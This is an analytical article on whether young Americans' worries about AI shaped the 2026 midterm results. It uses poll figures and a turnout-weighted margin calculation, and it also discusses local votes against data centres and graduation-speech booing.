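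Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The party gap among young adults was narrower on two of Harvard's 2025 questions about AI and work. Sixty-six percent of young Democrats and 59% of young Republicans saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and 52% of young Democrats and 37% of young Republicans expected it to take away more opportunities than it creates.

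Even if the parties' supporters differ on AI, voters may not see a clear choice between the parties. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, data centres' effect on utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. A voter who wants stricter AI rules has little reason to switch parties if both candidates promise them or if neither does.

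Opposition to Trump was also a stronger reason than AI for many voters' choice. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026), 81% of Democratic voters said they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump. Alarm about AI adds nothing to the Democratic margin among Democrats who would have voted against Trump's party anyway.

Low turnout further limits young people's influence. Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026) quotes the political scientist David Hopkins, who put turnout in 2022 at 26% among people under 30 and 64% among those over 60. At those rates, 100 older citizens cast about two and a half times as many votes as 100 young citizens.

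Young people's stated plans to vote are a poor guide to turnout. In a survey before the 2026 election, CIRCLE found that 56% of young people said they were extremely likely to vote, about twice the share who voted. In YouGov's survey for Alliance for Youth Power, about 90% of respondents who felt very prepared to vote said they definitely would, compared with about 25% of those who felt unprepared.

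### How far AI could have moved the national result

A simple formula gives a sense of scale:

effect on the margin = young people's share of voters × share of them who vote on AI × the margin among those people

If people under 30 are 12% of voters, 3% of them vote on the issue of AI, and these voters split 70 to 30 in favour of one party, they would add 0.12 × 0.03 × 0.40, or about 0.14 percentage points, to that party's margin.

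That calculation assumes those voters would otherwise have split evenly. Young voters as a whole favoured Democrats by 35 points in NORC's data, so a group that splits 70 to 30, a 40-point margin, is only five points more Democratic. If AI accounted for just those five points, the effect would be 0.12 × 0.03 × 0.05, or about 0.02 points.

The table replaces the assumed 12% with NORC's estimate that young people cast 11% of votes. For the share who vote on AI, it uses three values, which are the assumed 3%, the upper limit of 4% from Pew's July question, and AP-NORC's 35%. Pew's and AP-NORC's figures cover all ages, and no pollster has published the split among young people who vote on AI, so the last two columns depend on assumptions.

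| Share who vote on AI | Their split | Effect if they would otherwise have split evenly | Effect if they would otherwise have voted like other young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70–30 | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 4% | 70–30 | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| 4% | 100–0 | 0.44 points | 0.29 points |
| 35% | 70–30 | 1.54 points | 0.19 points |

By comparison, young voters' overall shift towards Democrats since 2024 was worth about 2.3 points on the national margin, or 0.11 × (35 − 14). AI could explain all of that shift only if about a quarter of young voters had based their vote on AI and all of them had voted Democratic, while the rest voted as young people did in 2024. The polls don't suggest anything close to that.

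Counting people up to 34 as young doesn't change the conclusion. Hopkins cites an estimate from a New York Times poll that voters aged 30 to 44 would outnumber those under 30 by two to one. If a third of the 30-to-44 group were 30 to 34, people aged 18 to 34 would cast about 18% of votes, and the first illustration would give 0.22 points instead of 0.14.

Even a small effect can decide a very close race, and voters who care about AI may be concentrated in a few districts. Transformer, which covers AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. The safety groups' success is weak evidence of voters' priorities, because campaign groups may back candidates who would have won anyway.

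### Local votes on data centres

The clearest electoral evidence of opposition to the AI industry came from votes on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict their construction, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

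These measures avoided two of the obstacles that keep opinions about AI from affecting congressional elections. Voters decided directly on data centres, without having to rank them against inflation or health care, and the two answers had clearly different consequences. This helps explain why voters rejected data centres so consistently while AI had little visible effect on other races.

The results don't show how young people voted, because officials count ballots without recording the voter's age. Suppose that 65% of a town's voters supported a restriction and that 11% of them were under 30. Support among older voters would then be 61% if every young voter supported the restriction, and 73% if every young voter opposed it. Both figures are believable, so the 65% result fits any level of support among the young. Towns that held votes may also differ from the rest of the country, since people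 are more likely to put a measure on the ballot where a developer wants to build.

Polls offer some evidence on age, but none closely compares young voters with other adults. In the CNBC poll of 18- to 34-year-olds, 80% of those who took a side wanted construction to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll of all adults, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one, so 77% of those who took a side were opposed. The similar percentages don't prove that age makes no difference, because people may accept data centres in general but object to one nearby. The polls cited by Stewart and Tanner found Gen Z more worried than adults overall about data centres' effects on the environment. Young voters therefore probably leaned the same way as the majority in most of these towns, but there is no evidence that they caused the results.

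People can oppose data centres without opposing AI. Capital B's report mentions utility bills, water use and air pollution, which could lead even someone who uses ChatGPT every day to vote against a data centre. Quinnipiac's Tamilla Triantoro told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year.

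### Protest on campus

Some young people have protested against AI outside elections. The best-known example is the graduates who booed speakers for praising AI in spring 2026, but Stewart and Tanner name only three such speakers, and American colleges hold thousands of graduation ceremonies each year. Speeches that graduates boo are also much more likely to make the news than speeches they applaud. The boos are consistent with the growth in anger that Gallup measured, but they can't show how common that anger is.

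Student petitions are also hard to interpret because they have different targets. In 2025, more than 1,000 people signed a petition asking the University at Buffalo to stop using software that detects AI-written work, after students complained of false accusations. The petitioners objected to how the university policed AI, and some may have been happy to use AI themselves. Signing a petition also takes less effort than voting, and an online petition can attract people who have never attended the university.

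Neither kind of protest amounts to a national movement. When the Harvard Gazette asked why young Americans weren't organising as young Europeans had over the cost of living, Betsy Fischer Martin, the IOP's director, replied that they had grown up with polarisation and distrust of institutions, so their problems hadn't arrived suddenly. Della Volpe said that youth movements abroad share a concern about corruption, concentrated power and whether young people's voices matter. AI companies could become a target for similar complaints in the United States, where 68% of young adults see the power of large corporations as a serious threat to their finances.
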